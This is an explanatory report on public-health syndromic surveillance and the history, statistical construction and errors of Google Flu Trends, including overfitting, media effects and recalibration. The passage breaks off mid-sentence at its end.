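More sensitive analyses would have caught the school outbreak, but they would also have raised hundreds of other alarms, and a quick review might not have picked it out. Most patients who come to an emergency department with vomiting or diarrhoea go home without a test, and their charts rarely record what they ate or whom they had been with. Six sick children from one school can therefore look much like six unrelated patients, unless someone asks where they go to school.

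## What has syndromic surveillance been useful for in practice?

Many health departments now use syndromic surveillance mainly to follow events they already know about, such as the flu season, a heatwave or a large fire. Public-health staff call this *situational awareness*, which means knowing how large an event is, where it is and whom it affects while it is still going on. It includes finding out that nothing unusual is happening.

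Doctors and laboratory staff, not surveillance systems, identified the first cases of West Nile fever in 1999 and of anthrax in 2001, according to *Biosurveillance*, a review of the field. Two years after the anthrax letters, *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics* reported that it was still unknown whether the new systems would detect an attack sooner than alert clinicians. The practitioners Dembek, Cochrane and Pavlin (2004) objected in a letter that readers might conclude that hospital-based surveillance was ineffective and unproven. Meanwhile, the departments that had the data were finding uses for it that the field's founders had not had in mind.

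Following a known event is statistically much easier than discovering an unknown one. In the earlier example of a city with one outbreak a year, 80% sensitivity and a 1% daily false-alarm rate meant that only 18% of alarms were real. If officials in November already think there is an even chance that flu has arrived, the probability that an alarm from the same system reflects flu is (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5), or 99%. The improvement comes entirely from the higher probability of flu before the alarm.

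### Six American health departments

For *Evaluation of Syndromic Surveillance Systems* (2018), Thomas, Yoon and colleagues interviewed staff at the health departments of Michigan, Washington State, Boston, Denver, New York City and Seattle, which had all run syndromic systems for more than ten years. Staff at all six said the systems had not been routinely useful or efficient for detecting outbreaks early.

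Three of those asked could give an example of a system that had outperformed traditional surveillance. In one, several people with stomach illness went to the same emergency department. The health department investigated, found further cases by searching its records, and concluded that a meal or food had caused an outbreak that would probably have gone unnoticed. In the other two, flu-like visits rose several days before the established flu systems showed an increase, and officials used the time to direct vaccination and advice to people at high risk.

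The departments reported more about using the data for situational awareness. Five used the data to follow flu, including the 2009 pandemic, and four used it to check rumours of outbreaks. All six tracked emergency visits for opioid overdoses and bad reactions to marijuana, which no formal surveillance system covered. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, the city's system showed a rise in mental-health visits. Boston then offered extra services and helped health-care providers prepare for more patients.

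The study covered only six departments. The researchers chose four whose long-standing systems they already knew, and those four recommended the other two. Two of the five researchers worked for departments in the study. People who work for these departments have good reason to speak well of their systems, which makes their agreement about early detection more convincing and their success stories less so. Three examples are also few for six departments with more than a decade of experience each.

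### Fires, heatwaves and large crowds

In 2005 an explosion and fire at the Buncefield oil depot sent a large plume of smoke over south-east England, including parts of Greater London. Elliot and colleagues describe how England's surveillance team checked NHS Direct calls and family doctors' consultations for increases in problems such as asthma and difficulty breathing. The team found no sign of an effect on public health and reported this to the national team managing the incident. Officials already knew about the fire, but daily counts could help them judge whether the smoke was making people ill.

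During a national political convention in Denver in 2008, a sensor signalled the presence of an organism that an attacker might use as a weapon. According to Thomas and colleagues, the health authority found no increase in the relevant syndromes in emergency visits and other surveillance data, and so avoided a large, costly response and decontamination effort.

How much reassurance officials should take from a flat count depends on whether a real threat would have raised it by then. If p is the probability of a real threat before anyone checks the data, Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains afterwards:

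P(threat | no alarm) = (1 − s)·p / [(1 − s)·p + (1 − f)·(1 − p)]

A flat count on the day after a suspected anthrax release would be weak evidence that nothing had happened, because most victims would not yet be ill. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the sensor is right, and the surveillance system has a 1% false-alarm rate. If a release would have set off an alarm 80% of the time by now, the lack of one lowers the probability of a release to about 2%. If it would have done so only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 9%.

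The same problem affects large public events. During the 2012 Olympics, England's team reported every day, largely to reassure officials that there were no outbreaks. In the later English simulations, even the best data stream had only a one-in-three chance of detecting water contamination that reached about 1,300 people a day in a large city. A report with no alarms could therefore be good evidence against a very large outbreak, but only weak evidence against one of that size.

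Heatwaves suit the method better because they affect a whole region and officials know when they occur. France built its emergency department system after the 2003 heatwave, as Smith, Elliot and colleagues (2019) note in *Syndromic surveillance: two decades experience of sustainable systems*. England has used its systems to measure the effects of heat and air pollution, and to track the fall in consultations with family doctors for stomach illness after infants began receiving a rotavirus vaccine.

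But a system built for one purpose may not record the data needed for another. *Estimating the burden of heat illness in England*, a study of the 2013 heatwave, used only the 18 emergency departments, of the 35 then sending data, whose coding systems could record heat illness.

### Two alarms that led to action

The best-documented American success followed the blackout that hit New York City on 14 August 2003. More people than expected went to emergency departments with diarrhoea over the next few days, and the syndromic system detected the increase across the city. According to Balter and colleagues, the health department sent doctors an alert on 17 August asking them to tell patients to throw away perishable food bought before the blackout. It put the same advice in a press release.

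The department then tested whether spoiled food was a plausible cause. In *Investigation of Diarrheal Illness Detected Through Syndromic Surveillance After a Massive Blackout*, Marx, Rodriguez and colleagues compared patients who had diarrhoea with patients who had come to the same emergency departments for other reasons. Among teenagers and adults, those with diarrhoea had 4.8 times the odds of having eaten seafood after the blackout and 2.7 times the odds of having eaten meat. The seafood estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 14.1), and younger children showed no such difference. Only 38% of the people selected for the study took part.

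Marx and colleagues call syndromic surveillance essential for detecting the increase, and action followed within three days. It is less clear that the action prevented illness. About two-thirds of the patients had heard advice to discard food, mostly from television and radio, but those with diarrhoea were no less likely than the others to have thrown food away.

A military system in French Guiana gave more advance warning. *Value of syndromic surveillance within the Armed Forces for early warning* (Meynard, Chaudet and colleagues, 2008) compared two ways of watching for dengue, a mosquito-borne virus, among the same 3,000 service personnel. The older system collected reports weekly and, between epidemics, counted only laboratory-confirmed cases. In the newer one, the same doctors reported suspected cases immediately. A suspected case was a sudden fever with symptoms such as headache or muscle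 pain and no evidence of another infection, particularly malaria.

The syndromic system raised its alarm in week 44 of 2005, in early November. When the researchers later applied the same statistical tests to both systems, the older one reached the alarm level in week 46 or 47. The study's text gives the syndromic system's lead as three to four weeks, but its tables show two to three.

The armed forces responded to the alarm by spraying insecticide throughout the camps, destroying or treating mosquito breeding sites, and having personnel cover their skin and sleep under nets. In the end, about 5 per 1,000 personnel had confirmed dengue, compared with 13 per 1,000 civilians. That difference does not show that the early response worked, because the personnel were mostly men, averaged 34 years old, and differed from civilians in their exposure to mosquitoes and access to medical care. Meynard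 and colleagues could not determine whether the response had prevented any cases.

The conditions were also unusually good for syndromic surveillance. Fifteen doctors looked after a small, well-defined population, and their definition of a suspected case was much more specific to one disease than the "fever" or "respiratory" categories used in a city's emergency departments. The civilian authorities nevertheless found the approach useful for measuring the outbreak's size. They added syndromic reporting in April 2006 and recorded about 16,200 suspected cases, while laboratories confirmed only 2,500.

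### Seasonal stomach illness

Syndromic surveillance has a better record with seasonal waves of stomach illness than with the local outbreaks that New York's system missed. *Early Detection and Monitoring of Gastrointestinal Infections Using Syndromic Surveillance* (Adedire, Love and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies from ten countries. Sixteen concluded that the systems could detect these infections earlier than traditional surveillance. Three more agreed with reservations, and another concluded that earlier detection required combining the two kinds of surveillance. Seven gave no clear answer, and two found no gain in speed.

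The review's selection rules favoured this result. Adedire and colleagues excluded outbreaks from contaminated food and water, so we can learn little from their figures about the local events that are hardest to detect. They also required a system to be in approved, continuous use, which would exclude one that a health department had tried and abandoned. Three of the six authors work for England's syndromic surveillance team. In the review's discussion, the authors describe almost half the evidence as inconclusive, much more than 24%. That would fit if they were counting all 13 studies that did not give an unqualified yes.

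The most practical examples in the review involve norovirus. One English study used an alert that triggered when vomiting accounted for at least 4% of calls to the telephone advice service for two weeks in a row, which gave up to four weeks' warning of pressure on the health service. In Sweden, searches on a health website rose two to three weeks before laboratory detections, and hospitals could use the time to prepare their infection-control teams. Norovirus was already known to return every year, so both systems only had to detect when that year's wave was starting.

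*Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections* (2025), the study behind the German indicator mentioned earlier, tested a similar use. It covered January 2019 to June 2023, and only 7 of 43 emergency departments met its strict quality criteria. Those seven had 864,353 visits, of which 18,158 (2.1%) matched the definition of a stomach infection. The researchers compared the weekly counts of these matching visits with national notifications of norovirus, rotavirus, *Campylobacter* and *Salmonella* infections, nearly all of which were laboratory-confirmed.

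The two series agreed best at the one-week lead, with a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.85). Among patients over 80 the correlation was only 0.22, so the counts were a poor guide to infections in that age group. Some of the overall agreement probably reflects the pandemic, since both series dropped sharply in the first half of 2020 and later recovered.

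A one-week lead in old data does not show that the indicator can give a week's warning in practice. The German researchers did not test any alarm rule, and they list automatic alarms and an evaluation on new data as future work. The indicator joined Germany's regular surveillance reports in December 2023, and officials used syndromic surveillance to monitor the European football championship the following summer.

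### COVID-19

Syndromic surveillance did not reveal the first spread of COVID-19 in the United States. *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* (2020) examined emergency visits in 14 counties that had early cases acquired in the community, including the counties that contain Seattle and Chicago. It counted visits that involved fever with cough or difficulty breathing, or that had a coronavirus diagnostic code. The share of these visits did not rise substantially before 28 February 2020, although the virus was already spreading.

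The flat count was some evidence against very widespread infection, which would probably have raised it. But it could not show whether there were a few hundred infections or none, particularly in the middle of the flu season.

By March the epidemic was large enough to stand out. On 8 March, New York City announced that the virus was spreading in the community. Only 26 residents had confirmed COVID-19, but emergency visits for flu-like illness were already increasing. The NYC Health Department (2020) published a chart of data up to 16 March, in which it labelled the increase an "atypical rise" and described it as unusual for the time of year. Testing was still scarce, so the emergency data gave information about the epidemic that confirmed cases could not. It is unclear how much the rise contributed to the announcement, or whether it led to earlier restrictions.

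The counts were also useful for estimating how many people had caught the virus. *Using influenza surveillance networks to estimate state-specific prevalence of SARS-CoV-2* calculated from the excess of flu-like illness in March that more than 8.3% of New York State's residents had been infected by 28 March, when confirmed cases amounted to 0.3% of the population. A later antibody survey found evidence that 14% had been infected by 29 March. The syndromic estimate was too low if read as a best guess, but it was far closer than the confirmed case count, which was too low by a factor of more than 40.

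### A measurable benefit or a lowered goal?

The United States funded most of its early systems to get warning of an attack, and situational awareness is a less ambitious goal. It is also one that a system can hardly fail to meet. If visits rise during an Olympic Games, the system has measured the impact, and if they stay flat, it has provided reassurance. Elliot and colleagues use a definition that covers both outcomes, the "impact (or absence of impact)" of a threat. Most of the favourable accounts also come from people who run the systems. Smith and colleagues, several of whom run such systems, acknowledge that little has been published about what the systems cannot detect.

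Knowing more about an epidemic does not necessarily help people avoid it. Balter and colleagues write that when norovirus or rotavirus arrives in New York, the health department can do little except remind schools and child-care centres about hand washing and keeping sick children at home. They are uncertain whether using the data this way prevents illness. Earlier knowledge of the flu season could at least help officials time their vaccination advice.

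Defenders' best argument for syndromic surveillance is that officials would have had worse information without it. In New York in March 2020, they would have relied on a count of confirmed cases that missed nearly all infections. In Denver, they might have begun decontaminating part of the city. Collecting the data also places little burden on hospitals, since they already record it for their own use and computers transfer it automatically. Smith and colleagues argue that one system should serve many purposes, because an increase in breathing difficulty could reflect an infection or polluted air, and officials need to know about either.

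Researchers can measure parts of this benefit by comparing a syndromic estimate with a later antibody survey, or by calculating how much earlier a syndromic count changes than laboratory reports do. Evidence that the information changed a decision is rarer and consists mostly of individual examples. Neither the New York nor the French Guiana study showed that acting earlier had prevented illness.

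Reviews of early detection are also inconclusive. Getsova and Rangelova (2026) describe the evidence as mixed and the benefits as highly dependent on a system's design and on health services' ability to respond. They report detection 2 to 14 days before laboratory confirmation. They give an average sensitivity of 47% for emergency department data and 53% across all sources, although they also describe emergency department data as the most sensitive.

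Those averages are an unreliable guide to performance. Getsova and Rangelova did not weight the studies by size or quality, and they warn against treating the figures as precise benchmarks. The studies also measured different things. One figure, 44%, is the share of patients with respiratory illness whom complaint codes correctly identified, not the share of outbreaks that set off an alarm. Another study in the same table reports 100% sensitivity for seasonal flu and 0% for seasonal adenovirus, another common infection, so an average of the two would misrepresent both.

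Most research is also retrospective. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks*, a systematic review, included 47 retrospective studies and only 15 prospective ones. It lists systems, including England's NHS Direct surveillance, that were found effective in one study but not in another.

Situational awareness is a more modest aim than early warning of an attack, but the evidence supports it better. The case for paying for it would be stronger if health departments recorded how the information changed their decisions. For incidents such as Buncefield, they could keep a record like England's alarm database, noting what officials planned to do before seeing the counts and what they did afterwards.

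## How did Google Flu Trends work, and how large were its errors?

From November 2008 to August 2015, the Google Flu Trends website estimated the level of flu-like illness in the United States from people's Google searches. It estimated the percentage of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, a figure CDC already published, rather than raising alarms as a health department's syndromic system does. CDC calculates that percentage from weekly reports by a large network of health-care providers, which serve here as the reference data.

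Google Flu Trends was appealing because it was fast. The CDC published its figures one to two weeks after the doctor visits they covered, while Google could process a day's searches by the next day. Google's *How we help track flu trends* (2008) presented the service as an example of using search data for the public good. CIDRAP's *Google uses search data to estimate US flu activity* (2008) reported the company's claim that searches revealed flu activity up to two weeks before official reports did.

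### From 50 million searches to one percentage

To build the model, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues started with the 50 million most common searches in the United States between 2003 and 2008 (*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, 2009). They counted each exact wording separately, so "flu indications" and "indications of flu" were different searches. For each week and place, they divided the count for each search by the total number of searches. The resulting query fraction does not rise merely because more people use Google.

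They then tested each search separately for how closely its share followed CDC's percentage in each of nine regions. The CDC data covered 128 weeks per region, from September 2003 to March 2007. For each search and region, the program fitted a line to 96 of the weeks and used it to estimate the other 32, then repeated this with different weeks held out until it had estimated all 128. A search's score was based on the average of 36 correlations, four for each region.

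The program used no information about what the words meant. "High school basketball" reached the top 100 because its season coincides with the flu season. To decide how many searches to keep, the team added up the shares of the highest-scoring ones and checked how well the total matched CDC's figures for the held-out weeks. The match was best with 45 searches, and adding the 81st, "oscar nominations", made it sharply worse. All 45 concerned illness or medicines, and the largest group, with 11 searches, was about complications of flu.

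The last step turned the combined share of these 45 searches into an estimated percentage of doctor visits:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁·logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that match one of the 45 queries, and ε is the error. The function logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%. The team fitted one pair of coefficients, β₀ and β₁, for all nine regions.

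As an invented example, suppose β₁ is 1 and 2% of visits are for flu-like illness when 0.1% of searches use one of the 45 queries. If that share of searches doubles to 0.2%, the estimate rises to 3.9%, whether the share doubled because twice as many people are ill or because healthy people have started searching too.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested the model on 42 weeks of held-out data, from March 2007 to May 2008. The average correlation with CDC's figures was 0.97, higher than the 0.90 for the weeks used to fit the model. The test was fair, but it covered little more than one ordinary flu season. CDC published no figures outside the flu season, so the team could neither fit nor test the model in summer. They warned that they could not be sure how people would search during a pandemic, and that worry among healthy people might push the estimates too high.

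Google's estimates matched CDC's doctor-visit data more closely than they matched laboratory-confirmed flu. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, compared Google's estimates for 2003 to 2008 with the share of laboratory tests that were positive for the flu virus and found a correlation of 0.72. CDC's doctor-visit data had a correlation of 0.85 with the same test results. Google's estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the doctor-visit data, which also include other infections.

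### The spring wave of 2009

In late April 2009, health officials detected a new strain of H1N1 flu in an outbreak in Queens, New York. Visits for flu-like illness jumped across much of the country in the week ending 2 May. This was the first flu outbreak since Google Flu Trends launched that differed much from an ordinary season, and Google's estimates hardly changed.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured the error by calculating each epidemic's excess illness. They added up the percentage points by which each week's figure exceeded a fitted Serfling baseline. For the spring wave, the national total was 10.3 in CDC's data and 0.3 in Google's live estimates, about 3% of CDC's figure. In the Mid-Atlantic states, the totals were 27.2 and 0.6. Google's national estimates never stayed above the epidemic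 threshold for two weeks in a row, so an alarm that required two consecutive weeks would not have gone off.

The gap was widest in New York City, where the wave was larger than any other flu epidemic of the decade. At the peak, flu-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate reached only 1.4%. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Google was estimating visits to doctors across the whole state. But Google's estimate stayed near its baseline throughout the epidemic, so it was of no use for detecting it.

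In *Google Disease Trends*, Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues later described the model as "slightly underestimating" the 2009 pandemic. The national error in spring was small in percentage points because the wave was small in most of the country. But CDC's figure peaked at 2.7% and Google's at 1.5%, a difference almost as large as the wave itself.

Google's formal evaluation was also favourable. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), written by Google staff and one CDC researcher, concluded that both the original model and its replacement "performed well prior to and during" the pandemic. However, the paper also reports that the original model's correlation with CDC's data was only 0.29 in the first wave, compared with 0.91 over March to December 2009. During the pandemic, the model's estimates were too low by an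 average of 1.4 percentage points, more than five times the average error for the six earlier seasons.

Olson and colleagues report an R² of 0.91 for the same model in the spring wave, or a correlation of about 0.95 instead of 0.29. The figures probably differ because Cook and colleagues left out two weeks around the start of May on account of the intense media coverage. Visits surged in those weeks, and a couple of extreme weeks can dominate a correlation over only a few months. The model missed nearly all the excess illness, but neither figure shows this.

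### The revision of September 2009

Google launched a revised model on 24 September 2009. The engineers fitted it to the same seasons as before, plus the period from 29 March to 13 September 2009, which included the wave the original model had missed. They also let the program choose from less common searches. The new model used about 160 searches, only 11 of which had been in the old one.

The table shows how much of the search volume in each model came from each type of search, according to Cook and colleagues.

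| Type of search | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Complication of flu, such as pneumonia | 42% | 6% |
| Symptoms of a complication | 6% | 11% |
| Specific flu symptom, such as fever | 6% | 39% |
| General flu symptoms | 2% | 30% |
| Cold or flu remedy | 12% | 4% |
| Antibiotic | 12% | 0% |
| Related disease, such as strep throat | 16% | under 1% |
| Term for influenza | under 1% | 3% |

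The original model relied on searches for bronchitis and pneumonia, which were less common than expected during the pandemic. The revised model relied mainly on searches about flu symptoms. It excluded "swine flu", a common search in 2009, because searches for that term had not tracked the CDC's figures in earlier seasons.

The revised model's estimates for the spring wave had a correlation of 0.945 with CDC's data. The engineers had used those same weeks to choose the searches, so the correlation is little evidence of how well the model would detect the next pandemic. Even with this advantage, it reproduced only 28% of New York City's excess illness that spring.

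The larger autumn wave was the revised model's first real test. Nationally, it did well. It estimated a peak of 7.1% in the same week that CDC's data peaked at 7.7%, although it captured only 74% of the excess. For New York City, its total was nearly right, but its estimated peak came three weeks too early.

Google also replaced its published history with the revised model's estimates. Anyone who downloaded the series after September 2009 would have seen about 94% of the spring wave's national excess, although Google had shown only 3% at the time. Olson and colleagues could measure the original error because they used data downloaded on 1 August 2009. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reported that a file on Google's site labelled as the 2009 model's results contained those of the 2008 model. Lazer and colleagues confirmed this only by finding an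 old copy of the site in the Internet Archive.

### The winter of 2012/13

For the next three years the national estimates attracted little criticism. Copeland and colleagues put the average weekly error between the launch and the 2012/13 season at 0.30 percentage points. That season was early and moderately severe. The table compares the two sets of figures around its peak.

| Week starting | CDC | Google | Google's figure as a multiple of CDC's |
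|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 1.3 |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 1.9 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 2.3 |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 2.3 |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 2.2 |

The size of the error depends on the comparison. Google's peak of 10.6% was 74% higher than CDC's peak of 6.1%, but the peaks fell in different weeks. In the week of Google's peak, its estimate was more than twice CDC's figure. Over the whole season, the excess above the baseline was 73.2 in Google's estimates and 27.3 in CDC's data, a ratio of 2.68. The gap is larger than in the other two comparisons because subtracting the baseline removes the ordinary level of illness, which both series contain. The same ratio was 2.08 for the Mid-Atlantic region and 2.96 for New York City.

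Google's estimate also peaked three weeks late, but part of that delay may be an artefact of Christmas. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, point out that people visit doctors less over the holidays, which raises the percentage of visits that are for flu-like illness. The number of visits for flu-like illness, rather than the percentage, peaked in the week starting 6 January, only a week before Google's estimate did.

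### A false early start

Overestimates also make the flu season appear to start too early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flu-like illness accounts for 1.2% of visits in early autumn and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. If the season starts when the figure passes an epidemic threshold of 2%, it starts in week 9, at 2.1%. An estimate that is always 50% too high begins at 1.8% and reaches 2.1% in week 2, seven weeks earlier.

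Olson and colleagues dated the start of each season to the first of several consecutive weeks above the threshold. In 2012 CDC's national figures crossed it in the second half of November, while Google's estimates crossed it in late September, eight weeks earlier. Google's estimates were nine weeks early in the Mid-Atlantic region. In New York City they crossed the threshold in mid-September, 11 weeks before the emergency department data did.

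Officials could easily have mistaken this for early warning, because the service existed to give advance notice and the season did turn out to be early. The model estimated illness in the current week, not in future weeks, so its estimates could properly be ahead of CDC's reports only by the week or two CDC needed to publish them. In the six seasons before the pandemic, the original model's national estimates had crossed the threshold anywhere from one week before CDC's data did to three weeks after.

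The same fault had appeared in the previous season, 2011/12, which was mild. Google's national estimates also crossed the threshold eight weeks early that season. In the first week of January 2012, Google estimated 2.86% and CDC reported 1.74%, so Google's estimate was almost two-thirds too high. Lazer and colleagues found that Google's figure was above CDC's in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

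Even an accurate model would have saved no time in New York City, because the city's emergency department data were available as quickly as Google's estimates. Olson's team included staff from the city's health department, which ran the emergency department surveillance system, so they had some interest in the comparison, but the reporting times do not depend on their judgement. The promised gain of one to two weeks applied only where existing data were slow.

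### Why a good fit was misleading

The original model matched past data very well, but this was a poor guide to its later performance. Olson and colleagues measured fit with R², the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line relationship with another can account for (1 is a perfect fit and 0 is none). They calculated it separately for the years used to build each model and the years after that.

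| Area | Original model: fitting period | Original model: afterwards | Revised model: fitting period | Revised model: afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The original model's "afterwards" period includes the 42 weeks for which its designers reported a correlation of 0.97. Their test was sound, but it covered a season similar to those used to fit the model. The pandemic differed from those seasons and accounts for much of the decline.

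The New York figure was 0.03, even though the fit was good both before the pandemic (R² of 0.87) and during the spring wave (0.78), because the relationship between the two series changed. In spring 2009 a very small rise in the estimate accompanied a very large rise in emergency visits, so no single line could describe both periods. A health department that interpreted the estimates based on earlier winters would have underestimated the rise in emergency visits during the spring wave.

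R² can also be high when the estimates are badly wrong, because it measures how consistently two series rise and fall together, not how close their values are. Suppose the true percentages over five weeks are 2, 3, 5, 3 and 2. One model estimates 4, 6, 10, 6 and 4, and another estimates 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.1 and 1.0. Both have an R² of exactly 1, although the first model's estimates are twice the true values and the second's show only a slight rise.

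Something close to this happened with Google's estimates. The national R² was 0.90 in 2012/13, when the estimated excess was 2.68 times too large, and 0.91 in spring 2009, when the estimates missed nearly all of the excess. The slope of the line shows the problem. It should be about 1, so that the estimate rises by one percentage point when the reference data do, but it was 1.91 nationally in 2012/13 and 0.05 in New York City in spring 2009. Olson and colleagues recommend judging such systems by the dates of the start and peak and by the total excess, as well as by correlation.

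Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics have exaggerated the errors. Across the ten federal health regions and the country as a whole, the mean squared error was 5.8 in 2012/13 but between 0.27 and 0.55 in each of the five other seasons from 2009/10 to 2014/15. The square roots of these figures give a typical error of about 2.4 percentage points in 2012/13 and 0.5 to 0.7 in the other seasons. Even half a point is a large error when CDC's figure is 2% or 3%. Martin and colleagues found that Google's estimate was within 10% of the national figure in only two of the 29 weeks between 2010 and 2013 when flu-like illness was above CDC's seasonal baseline.

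### Last revisions and closure

Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated its models every year and would continue to. Copeland and colleagues later acknowledged that the American model had not changed since 2009, because it had performed well. They blamed the overestimate on heavy media coverage of flu. Google announced a new version in October 2013, nine months after the false peak.

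The new version was better but still tended to be too high. Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates exceeded CDC's in 23 of 31 weeks, and they calculated that its 2013/14 peak was about 30% above CDC's. Martin and colleagues calculated that the peak was only 9% above. These results may differ because Google's peak came a week after CDC's, so comparing the peaks gives a smaller error than comparing figures for the same week.

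Before the 2014/15 season, Google had used CDC's data only to build the model, not to correct it during a season. *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014) announced a model for 2014/15 that would take in CDC's figures as they arrived. The new model's mean squared error that season was 0.34, up from 0.29 the year before, and Kandula and Shaman judged that the model was not a marked improvement.

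In August 2015, Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* announced that the company would stop maintaining its own Flu Trends site and give the search data to research groups at Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital, and to CDC, so they could build their own models. By then the service had covered 29 countries. Google did not explain why it was ending the service, but it kept the old estimates online.

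## Why did Google Flu Trends overestimate flu, and could it have been corrected?

Google blamed the overestimates on worried people who searched because flu was in the news. Outside researchers blamed how Google built the model and changes to the search engine itself. No single explanation accounts for all the errors, and nobody outside Google could determine the cause because the company never published the searches it used. But the errors followed a regular pattern, so Google could have removed much of the error without knowing its cause, by comparing its recent estimates with CDC's reports and adjusting for the difference.

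### Overfitting

Google's engineers picked the original model's 45 searches out of 50 million by testing them against only 1,152 weekly CDC figures. With so many candidates, some will match the flu figures by chance. If one in a million did (an invented rate), there would be 50 such searches, more than the model used. Statisticians call this problem overfitting, which means that the model fits features of the past data that are unrelated to what it is meant to measure and may not recur.

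The real odds were probably worse, because the data covered only about four winters and anything that peaks in winter looks somewhat like flu. Lazer and colleagues described the original model as "part flu detector, part winter detector". "High school basketball" was clearly irrelevant, but a search about bronchitis is harder to judge because it concerns illness and may still follow winter more closely than it follows flu.

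This explains well why the model missed a wave of flu in spring 2009. It explains the later overestimates less convincingly, since they came from the revised model, which was fitted to data that included that wave. When accidental matches stop holding, they should lower the estimates about as often as they raise them. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011, so something had probably raised the number of flu searches relative to the amount of flu.

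### News coverage

Copeland and colleagues blamed news coverage for the overestimate, and had known since 2008 that the model was vulnerable to it. When the service launched, the New York Times printed one of the searches in the model, and the number of people making that search rose immediately. The engineers had software to detect and remove sudden surges. Surges caused by news typically lasted three to seven days, but the software was not designed for searches that stayed high for a whole season, as they did in 2012/13.

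Lazer and colleagues doubted this explanation. Google supported it with a chart of news coverage and errors labelled 2004 to 2013, but the coverage data seemed to start only in 2010. The chart therefore left out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu scare of 2009, when coverage was probably at least as heavy and the revised model's estimates were relatively good. However, the engineers had fitted the revised model to data from both scares, so its good performance there is not surprising and counts less against Google's explanation.

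The timing is a stronger objection, because Google's estimate was already 65% too high in the first week of 2012. There was so little flu then that the error, in percentage points, was only about a fifth of the error a year later, and it attracted much less attention.

Both sides may be partly right. Google's estimate peaked at 10.6% in January 2013, in a week when CDC's was 4.5%. If Google's had again been 65% too high, it would have been 7.4%. On this rough calculation, a fault that was present a year earlier accounts for about half the error. The other half may have come from news coverage or something else that was new that winter.

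The engineers' own tests suggest that an old model caused much of the overestimate. The table shows their average results over the five weeks from 23 December 2012.

| Source | Average estimate | Difference from CDC |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | 4.8% | – |
| Google's live model | 9.3% | 96% too high |
| Same model, refitted to 2003–2012 | 7.2% | 51% too high |
| Elastic net | 5.6% | 17% too high |

Refitting the model to more recent data removed nearly half of the overestimate. The elastic net, a method that gives each search term its own weight instead of adding all the searches together, removed more than 80%. Google tried these alternatives only after the model had overestimated flu that season, so the comparison is biased in their favour. Even so, regular updates would probably have prevented much of the error, even with heavy news coverage.

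### Changes to the search engine

Lazer and colleagues thought changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. Google reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. In June 2011 it announced that its results would suggest additional searches, and in February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" would return possible diagnoses. A person who looked up flu might follow a suggestion and search for flu treatments as well.

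If each person with flu used to make two of the searches in the model and now makes three (these numbers are invented), the estimate would be about 50% too high every week, in mild and severe seasons alike. A lasting change like this fits two years of overestimates better than a burst of news does. The June 2011 announcement also came shortly before the long run of high estimates, while the one in February 2012 came too late to explain the large error that January.

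The evidence is indirect. Lazer and colleagues used Google Correlate, a public tool that found searches whose popularity matched a given series of numbers. Searches about flu treatments, and about how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with Google's errors. The new suggestions would encourage those searches, but so would alarming news. Nobody outside Google could check whether the model used those searches. Google Correlate covered only national data and returned none of the example searches Google published.

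Lazer and colleagues distinguish two ways data like these can drift from what they are supposed to measure. In *blue team* dynamics, the company providing a service changes it, which changes how people use it. In *red team* dynamics, the people under observation manipulate the count for their own purposes. For example, political campaigns have tried to make their candidates trend on Twitter because they knew journalists were watching. The researchers thought blue team changes had probably affected Google Flu Trends, and they saw no sign of red team manipulation.

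The surge after the New York Times article fits neither category well, since the article's readers were probably just curious. But it shows that publishing how a count works can change the count, which is why Google kept the list secret.

Secrecy also made mistakes harder to find. For the week of 6 October 2013, two files on Google's site, supposedly from the same model, gave estimates of 1.4% and 0.3%. CDC's figure was 1.3%. Lazer and colleagues tried to ask Google about its inconsistent files but could not find anyone to answer.

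### Subtracting last week's error

The errors in Google Flu Trends were autocorrelated, so an estimate that was too high one week was usually too high the next. They also varied with the time of year. These patterns made the errors partly predictable, so Google could have reduced them by subtracting the predicted error from each new estimate.

This is called recalibration. In the invented example below, CDC's figure for each week arrives a week later, and the correction subtracts last week's error from this week's estimate.

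| Week | Google's estimate | Correction | Corrected estimate | CDC's figure, a week later | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | none yet | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.0% | −1.0 | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 5.2% | −1.2 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The correction in week 2 works without anyone knowing why Google's estimate was a point too high in week 1, because the cause of the error is still present.

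The same calculation can be written another way:

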